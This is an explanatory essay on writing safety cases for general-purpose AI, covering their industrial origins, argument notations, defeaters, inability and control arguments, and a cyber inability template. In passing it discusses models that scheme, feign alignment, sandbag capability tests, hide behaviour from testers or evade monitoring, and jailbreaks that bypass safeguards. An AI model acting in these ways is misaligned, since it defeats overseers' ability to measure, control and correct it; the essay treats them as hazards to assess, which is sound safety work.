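# Safety Cases for General-Purpose AI and the Role of Capability Limits

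## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants and oil platforms in the UK must write one for their regulator, who can stop the work if the argument is inadequate. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and the British government have been trying to work out how to write safety cases for general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task and were not built for one defined use.

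Making a safety case for a general-purpose model is difficult partly because the model has no defined use. An engineer who argues that a reactor is safe knows what the reactor is for, but the developer of a model that drafts letters, writes code and answers chemistry questions cannot list in advance everything people will ask of it. One way to address this is to argue from capability limits, which are bounds on what a model or system can do. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the risk of its being used for that purpose depends much less on who is using it.

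### The definition

Most writers on AI borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), which engineers know as Defence Standard 00-56. The standard defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and must conclude that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

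A safety case must be a structured argument, so much of what companies produce when asked about safety, such as a folder of test reports or a checklist of good practices, does not qualify. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress that the argument must be about an outcome (the system is safe enough), not the process the developer followed. The developer has the burden of proof, so reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

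The evidence in a safety case can include test results, analysis, operating history and expert judgement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). Defence Standard 00-56 requires this evidence to be diverse, so that one mistaken item does not invalidate the whole argument. It also requires more and better evidence for systems that are riskier, more complex or less familiar. Nobody has much experience with a newly trained AI model, so under this rule its safety case needs more evidence than a new pump's would.

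The claim covers only the given application and environment. A lorry that is safe on a motorway may not be safe on a frozen lake. The "system" can include people and procedures as well as equipment and software, so a safety case for an aircraft may have to cover the mechanics who maintain it.

A safe system can still carry some risk. The Ministry of Defence asks contractors to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, and the remaining risk must still be tolerable. Someone has to decide what is tolerable, because test results cannot settle that question. Once the system enters service, the contractor has to keep the case up to date, collect data from use, and fix the system if the data refute the case.

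### Where the practice comes from

Older safety law mostly told firms what to do. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, gives the example of British rules from 1965 for power presses, which stamp metal. After setting the tools on a press, a factory could not use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 instead set a goal: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The factory had to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

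Prescriptive rules can work very well. Many people credited the power press rules, and the inspectors who enforced them, with a dramatic fall in accidents. Problems arise when technology changes faster than the rules, or when a firm meets every requirement without understanding its own risks. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) describes a shift in British regulation towards setting goals and leaving firms to show that they have met them, which they do with a safety case.

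Nuclear power was the first industry to use safety cases. Under an act of 1965 every British nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case. In 1972 an inquiry under Lord Robens set out the general principle that those who create a risk must control it. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. An accident at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive, under which British manufacturers had to write safety reports on their hazardous sites. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and the offshore industry had to adopt them. The defence ministry wrote them into Defence Standard 00-56 in 1996 and later required them for ships, military aircraft and land systems. Civil aviation and the railways also use them.

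Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit of a safety case comes from having to write it. While preparing a case for a platform from the 1970s, one operator discovered long stretches of pressure relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. But a case can also become mere paperwork, as Haddon-Cave (2017) said of the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. AI researchers have borrowed a method with a long record in other industries. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works, although practitioners mostly believe it does. Such evidence is hard to get when the accidents in question are rare.

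### How a case is built

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe a case as a tree. At the top is the main claim, below it are the sub-claims that support it, and at the bottom is the evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Suppose a surveying firm wants to fly a small drone over a quarry. Its case might contain five claims:

1. The drone is safe to fly over the quarry in wind of up to 10 metres per second.
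2. The drone holds its course in wind up to that speed.
3. The crew grounds the drone whenever the wind is stronger.
4. Nobody stands under the flight path.
5. The drone can hurt someone only by drifting off course or by falling on a person below.

Claim 1 is the top claim. A wind tunnel report supports claim 2, flight logs support claim 3, and a site plan with a record of gate checks supports claim 4.

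Claim 5 is easy to forget. The top claim follows from claims 2 to 5, but claims 2 to 4 alone only make it plausible, because the drone might be dangerous in some way that nobody listed, such as a lithium battery that catches fire in dry grass. Bloomfield and Rushby call claim 5 a side claim, or an assumption, and want authors to write such claims down wherever an argument needs one, so that any doubts are visible. The claim then needs support, usually from a systematic search for what could go wrong.

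The battery is a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) also uses a drone example, in which the claim that the drone can fly safely in current wind conditions has the defeater "Unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". Philosophers distinguish undercutting defeaters from rebutting ones. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim, such as the fact that the wind tunnel blew steady air but quarries are gusty. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that the same model of drone hit a fence last month in a light breeze.

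Reviewers and authors are supposed to look for defeaters and settle each one. In the scheme that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies to AI, the team either refutes a defeater and drops it, or sustains it and changes the argument or the system. The surveying firm could test its drone in gusts, or lower the wind limit in claim 1. Some doubt will always remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby ask that the authors know about it and consciously accept it.

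They also have a useful way to think about whether evidence is any good. Write c for the claim and e for the evidence. It is not enough that e is likely if c is true, since e might be just as likely if c is false. One measure, which they take from Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the two:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Values near zero mean the evidence is worthless, and negative values mean it counts against the claim. Suppose a good drone passes the steady-air test 95% of the time, and a drone that cannot cope with gusts passes it 90% of the time. A pass then scores 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03. If the good drone also passes a gust test 95% of the time but the bad drone passes it only 10% of the time, a pass there scores 0.85/1.05, or about 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally want people to calculate these scores. The measure is useful as a reminder to ask whether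 the same result would have occurred even if the claim were false. That question matters a great deal for AI, where a model's failure at a dangerous task is good evidence of inability only if a capable model would have succeeded.

### Two notations

Real safety cases can be very long, and readers may miss a gap in the argument if it is written only in prose, so engineers draw the argument as a tree. The two common notations are Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), which the London consultancy Adelard developed, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. They differ mostly in vocabulary and box shapes.

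| Part of the case | In the quarry example | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that is true or false | The drone holds its course in wind of up to 10 m/s | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| How the lower claims support the higher one | Go through each way the drone could hurt someone | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| A pointer to a test, record or analysis | Wind tunnel report | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
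| A statement the argument relies on | Drifting and falling are the only dangers | Side claim | Assumption (oval marked "A") |
| Definitions and setting | Map of the quarry | Text within the claim | Context |

A diagram of a safety argument lets readers see which step to challenge. A neat diagram doesn't prove anything, though, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes a warning to that effect.

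*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a CAE case that links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no "argument" box in between. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lets authors skip the argument when the approach is straightforward or the audience understands it well. But getting from a set of test scores to "no risk of novel cyberattack" is not straightforward, so the criticism seems right.

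### Safety cases for AI

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Safety Cases*, which proposed a framework for arguing that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The UK AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, also started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. The institute did not think anyone could yet write a full case for models much more capable than those available then, so it planned "sketches", which lay out the argument in detail and guess at the evidence. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators might use safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

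Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and most later work uses their list:

- **Inability:** the AI system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
- **Control:** the system might manage it if left alone, but measures around it, such as monitoring, prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
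- **Deference:** AI advisors at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the system is safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful.

People often confuse a safety case, which covers one frontier system, with a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for all of its frontier systems. The framework says which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, it might allow the release of any model that scores below some capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company thinks a particular harm becomes realistic. Showing that a new model scores below the threshold proves that the company followed its policy, but a safety case must also show that the threshold is in the right place, as Buhl and colleagues point out.

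Feakins and colleagues criticize AI researchers for adopting the term "safety case" but leaving out much of the practice. In older industries, the case starts with the design and continues until the system is scrapped, whereas AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because of successful test flights. Defence Standard 00-56 supports their account of the older practice, since it requires the contractor to address the system's full life. Clymer and colleagues did concentrate on deployment, though they noted that their framework could extend to decisions about further training. Still, an aircraft designer can calculate a good deal about a wing before building it, while AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it.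 AI safety cases will therefore probably rely more on testing, even if developers adopt the full-life approach.

### Measured and imposed limits

A capability limit can be measured by testers or imposed by design, restriction, agreement or law. The quarry drone could have both kinds. If its battery lasts twenty minutes in tests, it has a measured limit that keeps it from reaching a town an hour's flight away. Software that stops it at the quarry fence would be an imposed limit. The measured limit may be wrong if the test was poor, and it no longer applies if someone fits a bigger battery. The imposed limit fails if someone switches the software off.

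Inability arguments usually rest on measured limits. Clymer and colleagues have testers ask what users or the AI itself could do if the system were unrestricted, for example if anyone could download it. Control arguments rest on imposed limits, and need evidence that neither users nor the AI can get around them. People choose a capability threshold, which is separate from both kinds of limit, and then test whether the model's measured limit lies below it.

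The distinction is less clear when developers change the model itself. Feakins and colleagues mention altering training to limit what a model can do with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Developers impose that limit, but only a test can show whether the training worked. Any copy of the model also has the limit, though further training might undo it. Monitoring, however, runs on the developer's servers, so a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would have the capability without the monitoring. A case that relies on monitoring therefore also needs a claim that nobody can steal the weights.

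## Stating what is claimed when a system can be used for anything

Developers can write a safety case for a general-purpose model, but it has to make a narrower claim than "the model is safe", because nobody can list all the model's uses. Some researchers would limit the claim to a short list of catastrophes, others to one product in one setting.

### What a conventional case relies on

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantages engineers have when they write a safety case for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. They know where the system ends, and they have a detailed specification and established ways of finding out how it could fail. In fault tree analysis, for example, they work back from a hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The system gives the same output for the same input, and once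 engineers have validated the design, it mostly stays the same until someone deliberately changes it, so old test results still apply.

A general-purpose model offers very little of this, as a comparison with the quarry drone shows.

| A conventional case relies on | The quarry drone | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| A known boundary | Aircraft, software and crew | The model, plus whatever prompts, tools and software people connect to it |
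| Listed hazards | It drifts off course or falls | Developers discover some abilities only after training or release |
| Defined operating conditions | One quarry, in wind up to 10 m/s | Open-ended use by anyone with an account |
| A stable design | The same drone until the firm modifies it | The developer may update the model without telling the firms that build on it |

Lee and colleagues admit that older industries also deal with probabilities, human error and systems that drift over time. With AI, though, much of the uncertainty comes after training.

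Risk managers normally begin by listing the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. A list written for a model without tools would in any case be out of date as soon as someone gave the model a web browser.

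A safety case is still possible. Defence Standard 00-56 requires a given application and environment, but it doesn't require them to be narrow. Buhl and colleagues think the environment will often be a widespread release in which many people use the system however they like, and that assessing every risk scenario individually in such a release is virtually impossible. The developer therefore needs a way to argue about harm without going through the uses one at a time.

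### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, by three safety engineers at the University of York (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), supplies useful terms for this problem. Downstream safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the same robot mostly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Upstream safety concerns the model itself, whatever the application, including whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

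McDermid and colleagues are wary of analysing a component without knowing its use, although some standards allow it. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to every wheel, one to each front wheel and one to the back axle, or motors only at the rear. Analysing all these arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual car. A language model has vastly more possible uses than the motor has arrangements.

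However, some failures matter almost regardless of the system in which a component is used. When an aircraft engine bursts, the aircraft loses that engine's thrust, and flying fragments can also cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines. Aviation engineers call this a "particular risk" and analyse it separately because its effects reach so far. McDermid and colleagues suggest treating dangerous AI capabilities the same way. This is probably the best justification for an upstream case, because if a model could walk a novice through making a pathogen, it would hardly matter whether the novice reached it through a homework app or a customer service bot.

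The analogy has limits. An AI system that can acquire computing power for itself might use it to attack a hospital, search for signs of cancer, or draw pictures of cats, so McDermid and colleagues think its risk or benefit can be assessed only for a specific application. They also point out that downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours, whereas tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) show success rates in the tens of percent. Whether such rates are acceptable depends on what a successful jailbreak lets someone do.

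### From "the model is safe" to a testable claim

Suppose a company is about to release a chat assistant, and its draft safety case begins with "the model is safe". The company would need to make several decisions to turn this into a claim that a reviewer could challenge.

The company must decide whether its claim covers the model alone or the whole system. If it planned to publish the weights, it would have to make the claim about the model alone, since anyone could run the model without the company's filters. This company will keep the weights on its own servers, so it writes, "The assistant, with the filters and monitoring in Annex A, is safe." It must then also argue that nobody will steal the weights.

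The claim also depends on who will use the model. When only employees use it, the company knows who they are, but it may give the model access to its own code and computers, so the main worry could be what the model does by itself. Public release also gives access to strangers with bad intentions. For a public release, the company might claim, "The assistant is safe to offer to anyone with a free account." If staff will also use it to write the company's software, that use needs a separate argument.

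"Safe" still covers everything from offensive jokes to mass murder. The company decides to limit this claim to biological attacks and address other harms in separate claims. But "the assistant does not help with biological attacks" is too strict, because even helping an attacker book a van would count as help. The claim needs to specify a size of harm and a probability. Clymer and colleagues count billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as a catastrophe, and some laws have their own definitions. The company borrows its figures from an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which defines unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

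Even if each model stays within a risk limit, the total risk can grow with every release. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* gives the example of a company-wide limit that keeps total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If the company expected to release twenty models, each could add about 0.0125% on average.

Finally, the claim can be about absolute or added risk. Somebody might carry out a biological attack next year even if the assistant did not exist, so the company decides to claim that the assistant adds very little. It then needs a baseline. If the baseline includes every rival's model, each company could truthfully claim to add almost nothing while the industry together adds a great deal. The company chooses a world with only search engines and textbooks, and ends up with this:

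> Offering the assistant to anyone with a free account, under the filters and monitoring in Annex A, raises the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people by less than one in ten million, compared with a world where people have only search engines and textbooks. This claim covers the first twelve months after release.

Nobody can test this claim directly, because no company can watch ten million years of attacks. But the claim is now specific enough to identify what evidence would count. If novices with the assistant got much further on a realistic laboratory task than novices with a search engine, that would be evidence against the claim. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to replace the probability with something easier to measure, such as a capability threshold. The company would then have to justify the threshold. It would also have to define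 words like "attack" and "realistic". This step is easy to neglect, and outside reviewers found undefined terms even in a safety case that Google DeepMind published.

### Restricting the case to catastrophes

The claim about the assistant follows Buhl and colleagues, who restrict their case to catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Their example is an imaginary trillion-parameter model that anyone can use with a free account. The developer identifies which capabilities could lead to catastrophe, consults experts on where to draw a red line for each, and tests whether the model crosses any of them. The developer also allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and has to write a new case once improvements exceed that allowance.

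Companies had already been working in roughly this way. In the frameworks that McDermid and colleagues compare, Google DeepMind listed autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research as areas to watch. OpenAI listed cybersecurity, autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The lists overlap a lot, but only OpenAI's includes persuasion and only Google DeepMind's includes AI research. Both companies presumably thought hard about what could cause a catastrophe, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt any claim that a list is complete. The safety case depends on that claim, just as the quarry case depended on there being only two ways for a drone to hurt someone.

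This approach also deliberately leaves out many risks. Buhl and colleagues mention failures in high-risk settings and the diffuse effects of millions of people using a system, neither of which depends much on dangerous capabilities. A model could pass every test for weapons and hacking capabilities and still give bad medical advice. Leaving these risks out seems reasonable because it makes the safety case feasible to write, provided that the company doesn't shorten the conclusion to "safe" when it announces the result.

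### The York BIG argument

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, want one case to cover the everyday harms as well. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument has four kinds of module, each with its own top claim:

- **Ethics:** benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected.
- **System:** the whole AI system, including hardware and people, is sufficiently safe throughout its life.
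- **Purpose-specific model:** a model trained for one job meets the safety requirements that the system places on it.
- **General-purpose model:** the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes.

The ethics module is at the top because making a system safer can cause other harms. One example is a robot that helps people dress at home and lets a support team monitor it. The monitoring may protect a vulnerable user from injury, but it also intrudes on their privacy while they are partly undressed, which an engineer who looked only at injuries would miss.

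Below the ethics module, the argument is meant to trace each technical requirement back to a harm. One example is a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can injure a patient. The model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while doctors treating the same patients had made one in 3%. The researchers added a penalty for large changes, altered the model's inputs and retrained it, which reduced its rate to 8%. A reviewer can trace the penalty term in the training formula back to the injury it is meant to prevent.

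The sepsis example works because everyone knows what the model is for. The module for general-purpose models is much less detailed. It takes the four arguments of Clymer and colleagues (inability, control, trustworthiness and deference) and redraws them in Goal Structuring Notation, with one branch for each capability. Habli and colleagues accept that context alone is not enough. They think developers should establish, with high confidence, that models do not hide behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, while others should assess the risk once they know where the model will be used. They also object to treating help with weapons as a property of the model alone, since the harm requires a person with the intention and resources to use what the model provides.

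A hospital or manufacturer could therefore write most of a BIG case, but would need the general-purpose module from the company that trained the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which works through a decision by a fictional firm, RobotCorp. The firm makes robots that work alongside people, and wants an AI agent to write the code for them. The paper studies the danger of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, partly because Google DeepMind had published a case on scheming that could serve as the missing component. It found that frontier developers do not generally supply such component cases, although customers would benefit from them. Until they do, the BIG argument is a good plan that lacks the module the rest depends on.

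### A taxonomy and a template

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, to find out what people put in safety cases. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, and offer templates that safety case writers can fill in and combine. There are three main groups of claims: that the system is safe, either outright or by comparison; that it is safe under certain conditions; and that it is safe because of what it cannot do. These claims differ in what would refute them.

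| Type of claim | Example, adapted from Lee and colleagues | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces | Hard to say until someone defines "acceptably" |
| Marginal | It is at least as safe as the previous version on tests of misuse | A test of misuse on which it does worse |
| Constrained | It is safe with text from internal sources and authorised staff | Harm that occurs within those conditions |
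| Capability-limited by controls | It cannot connect to the internet | One successful connection |
| Capability-limited by its own nature | It cannot deduce information outside an approved body of knowledge | A prompt that draws such information out |

The types can overlap, and the assistant's earlier claim is both marginal and constrained. The taxonomy's types of argument include comparing a system with a baseline, estimating risk, and appealing to a standard. Evidence includes formal proofs, records from real use, and red-team tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

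The review also found that authors often claim a system is "no worse than" another without stating whether the other was ever shown to be safe, and often report tests without explaining how independent, recent or reproducible they were. The templates try to prevent these faults by requiring authors to name the comparison and any threshold, set standards for the evidence, and list the changes that would force a new assessment. A company still has to decide which harms matter and how much risk is too much, but a template can make omissions obvious.

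Lee and colleagues count refusal as a capability limit when it comes from the model's training, and as a control when it comes from a filter. But a model trained to refuse a task may still be capable of it. If a jailbreak or a little extra training can bring the ability back, it is safer to treat the refusal as a safeguard and reserve the term "inability" for models that would fail even if they attempted the task.

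### Is it still a safety case?

Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI researchers should call their work "safety cases". Researchers usually justify using safety cases in AI by their record in older industries, but that justification fails if they abandon the techniques responsible for the record. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases neglect development, skip steps between evidence and claim, and are vague about hazards. One example is goal misspecification, where a developer trains a system towards something other than what was intended. It is unclear whether this becomes a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars or kill a certain number of people, and who decides.

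In their preferred method, a team defines the system and its context, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. The team removes the hazards it can and reduces the rest, and a named "risk owner" accepts or rejects the remaining risk. The safety argument comes out of this work, and a case made without that work risks being only paperwork.

An argument drawn in Goal Structuring Notation illustrates the method. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under it are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not, and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each event has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with published research as evidence.

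Feakins and colleagues also go through the weapons risk in steps. The model has the capability because its training data include the relevant science and are too vast to clean completely. Developers can use human feedback to train the model to refuse, but this works imperfectly. They can then add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may accept side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more. For deception, Feakins and colleagues cite OpenAI and the research group Apollo, who used deliberative alignment to cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%.

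The example shows how to spread a case across a system's life, but it doesn't establish its own top goal. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they picked two hazards out of many, so a third could still cause the catastrophe. And "under 1%" in a set of tests is very far from one in ten million a year. They also point out that even a tiny chance of human extinction makes the severity in a risk assessment infinite, and they suggest using the British rule that a risk should be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". That rule lets people stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly excessive, and it is hard to see how any cost could be grossly excessive if the harm is infinite.

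In 2024, Buhl and colleagues had a partial answer to the complaint that development is neglected. They recommended that developers sketch the argument before and during training, and use it to choose safeguards such as filtering the data. After release, developers would check whether the claims still held, for instance by tracking how often the model actually refused harmful requests. Both sides therefore agree on the principle, and the complaint is about what researchers have done since. The review by Lee and colleagues supports the critics on this point, since no more than a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring in use.

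The complaint about hazards seems weaker. Clymer and colleagues set a figure for catastrophe to decide which outcomes their case covers. A developer can still treat goal misspecification as a hazard at every scale and write a separate case for the smaller harms.

Safety engineers sometimes disagree about what the established method is. Clymer and colleagues suggested that a red team write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. McDermid and colleagues, including Habli, who also co-wrote the Feakins paper, think the idea might have considerable merit.

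### Accidents and adversaries

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a more basic objection. Safety engineers, he says, mostly struggle with complexity. An airliner has a huge number of parts, and engineers understand each of them but must work out whether they will fail too often in normal service. The AI risks that companies want to address with safety cases involve an adversary, who may be a malicious user or the AI itself. The software around the model might be quite simple, while the danger comes from a single component that nobody understands well. He adds that attempts to adapt safety cases to adversaries are still experimental.

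The failure rate in testing is a rather poor guide to the failure rate in use when attackers are looking for failures. If a model refuses 9,999 harmful prompts out of 10,000, an attacker will look for the exception and may post it online, where anyone can use it. A drone that survives 9,999 gusts out of 10,000 doesn't face this problem, because gusts aren't chosen to make it crash.

One reply to Shlegeris is that companies would do more safety research if they had to show that risk was acceptable, whether the risk came from an accident or an enemy. Another is that a convincing case for a powerful AI system may be impossible at present, but that this is a fact about the system that the public should hear. Shlegeris conceded that researchers might one day show that an AI is not an adversary at all. Habli and colleagues conclude from AI's hacking abilities that safety and security engineers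 should work much more closely together.

The objection probably applies to the evidence but not to the structure of a safety case. A company facing attackers can still set out claims and look for defeaters, but it has to replace random trials with determined attacks, and it can never be sure that the next attacker won't be cleverer. This weakens a case most when it relies on filters or refusals. A case that relies on inability is less affected, because no attacker can extract an ability that the model does not have.

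## The argument from what a model cannot do

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may leave the diamond alone because he is honest, because he is in jail, or because he is an infant who cannot walk yet. In the last case, nobody needs to assess his character or the jail. A developer who makes an inability argument claims that the model, like the infant, is incapable of causing the harm in question.

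For a single harm, the argument has four premises and a conclusion. C stands for some capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

1. This harm requires C.
2. If the model had C, the tests would have revealed it.
3. The model did not show C in the tests.
4. Nothing available during the validity period (the time for which the developer claims that the case holds) will supply C.
5. So the risk of this harm from the model is acceptable.

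If the four premises are true, the model cannot cause the harm. In practice the developer will be a little unsure of each one. If these doubts are independent, a developer who is 95% sure of each premise can be only about 81% sure of all four. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a similar calculation for a seven-component fragment of a cyber safety case, in which 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. A 19% chance that the argument fails is large when the harm in question is thousands of deaths. The chance of catastrophe is lower, because a model whose developer missed C may still never help anyone do harm.

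### What supports the premises, and what defeats them

To show that a harm requires capability C, a developer needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the system could lead to that harm. A red team lists the ways a user or the AI itself might cause the harm and looks for an ability that all of them need. If any route avoids C, the premise is false. Clymer and colleagues therefore add that the red team must be roughly as good at finding such routes as the attackers it stands in for, a standard that a few employees with two weeks may not meet.

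Testers cannot ask a model to attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous one. They also have to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. A developer can show that a model has an ability by having it succeed at a task. Showing that it lacks one is harder, because a model that failed might have succeeded with a better prompt. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers train the model on human demonstrations of the task and see whether it still fails. Even this can miss an ability, for example if the model could do the task in a way that no human demonstrated, or if it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The premise can also be circular if engineers designed the test on the assumption that no AI has the ability, because such a test may be useless for finding out whether this one does.

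The easiest premise to support is that the model did not show C, since the developer can hand over transcripts and let someone else check the marking. But a team that is careless or wants this result can make the premise true by choosing tasks that are too hard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a team that notices its proxy task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

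The premise about what will become available later is probably the one that developers can support least well. Someone might train the model further, connect it to new tools, or write better scaffolding (the software around a model that organises its work). In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolding for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. With no change to its weights, the small model's score rose from about 0.49 to 0.76 on average, and to 0.91 with the best scaffold. An attacker who has the stronger model will often not need the weaker one, but the stronger model may cost too much or refuse to help.

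Developers can respond by monitoring new techniques, forecasting, or leaving a safety margin, which is the distance between the model's measured ability and the capability threshold. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task to see how close the model is to doing the full task. If it can do only the easiest version, the developer has less reason to worry that scaffolding built in the next year will take it past the threshold.

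### Which claims a limit removes

Inability arguments are attractive because they let the developer leave several difficult questions unanswered.

| Question | If the model lacks the ability | If the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model choose to cause harm? | Drops out | The developer must answer it or contain the model |
| Do any users want to cause harm? | Drops out, because the developer assumes that someone will try | Matters for deciding who gets access |
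| Do refusals, filters and monitoring work? | Drops out | Usually the core of the case |
| Do the risk models cover every serious route to harm? | Remains | Remains |
| Would the tests have revealed the ability? | Remains | Remains, for the ability to get around safeguards |
| Could someone modify the model later? | Remains | Remains |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Remains, but matters less | Remains, and theft removes most safeguards |

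An argument from what a model cannot do avoids some of the hardest questions in the field. Clymer and colleagues think a cautious argument that an advanced model is trustworthy would probably need fundamental research advances, whereas a company could test for dangerous abilities immediately.

Theft remains a concern because a thief can train a stolen model further, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy if a new technique makes it dangerous. A developer who relies on watching for new techniques therefore has to keep the weights secure, while one whose model has a very large safety margin might not need to.

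One example claim from Lee and colleagues is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No developer could show this for a large model, since someone with enough money and data could use it as the starting point for a much better one. The claim needs to state a limit on the attacker's resources.

Evidence of inability can also support safety cases for stronger models. Clymer and colleagues would use the same sort of proxy tasks to show that neither users nor the model can evade a developer's monitoring. They rate the plain inability argument strong for practicality and for the confidence it can provide, but weak for how well it will scale as models become more capable. They expect any system that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous abilities too.

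### The cyber template

The first detailed inability case for AI was about hacking. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, sets out how a developer could argue that a model does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. Developers were already treating poor results on hacking tests as a reason to release models, but nobody had written the reasoning down in full. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

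Goemans and colleagues wrote the template for 2024 models and called it a proof of concept. A developer could not honestly complete it for every model today. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

The template moves from risk models to proxy tasks, evaluation settings and then results. Each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues sort attackers into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. "Uplift" means the AI raises an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier. The table traces one branch from the top claim down to a test result. Each claim follows from the one below it only if the statement in the right-hand column is also true.

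| Level | Claim | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The model poses no risk of novel attacks either, and every attack is either conventional or novel |
| Kind of attack | The model gives no uplift in conventional attacks, even without safeguards | The developer has picked the right risk models |
| Risk model | It gives a technical non-expert no uplift in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | The proxy tasks and pass marks are adequate, and the model also fails the tasks on exploiting flaws |
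| Proxy task | It gives no such uplift on a set of flaw-finding exercises | The developer has tested in enough settings, and the model fails in each |
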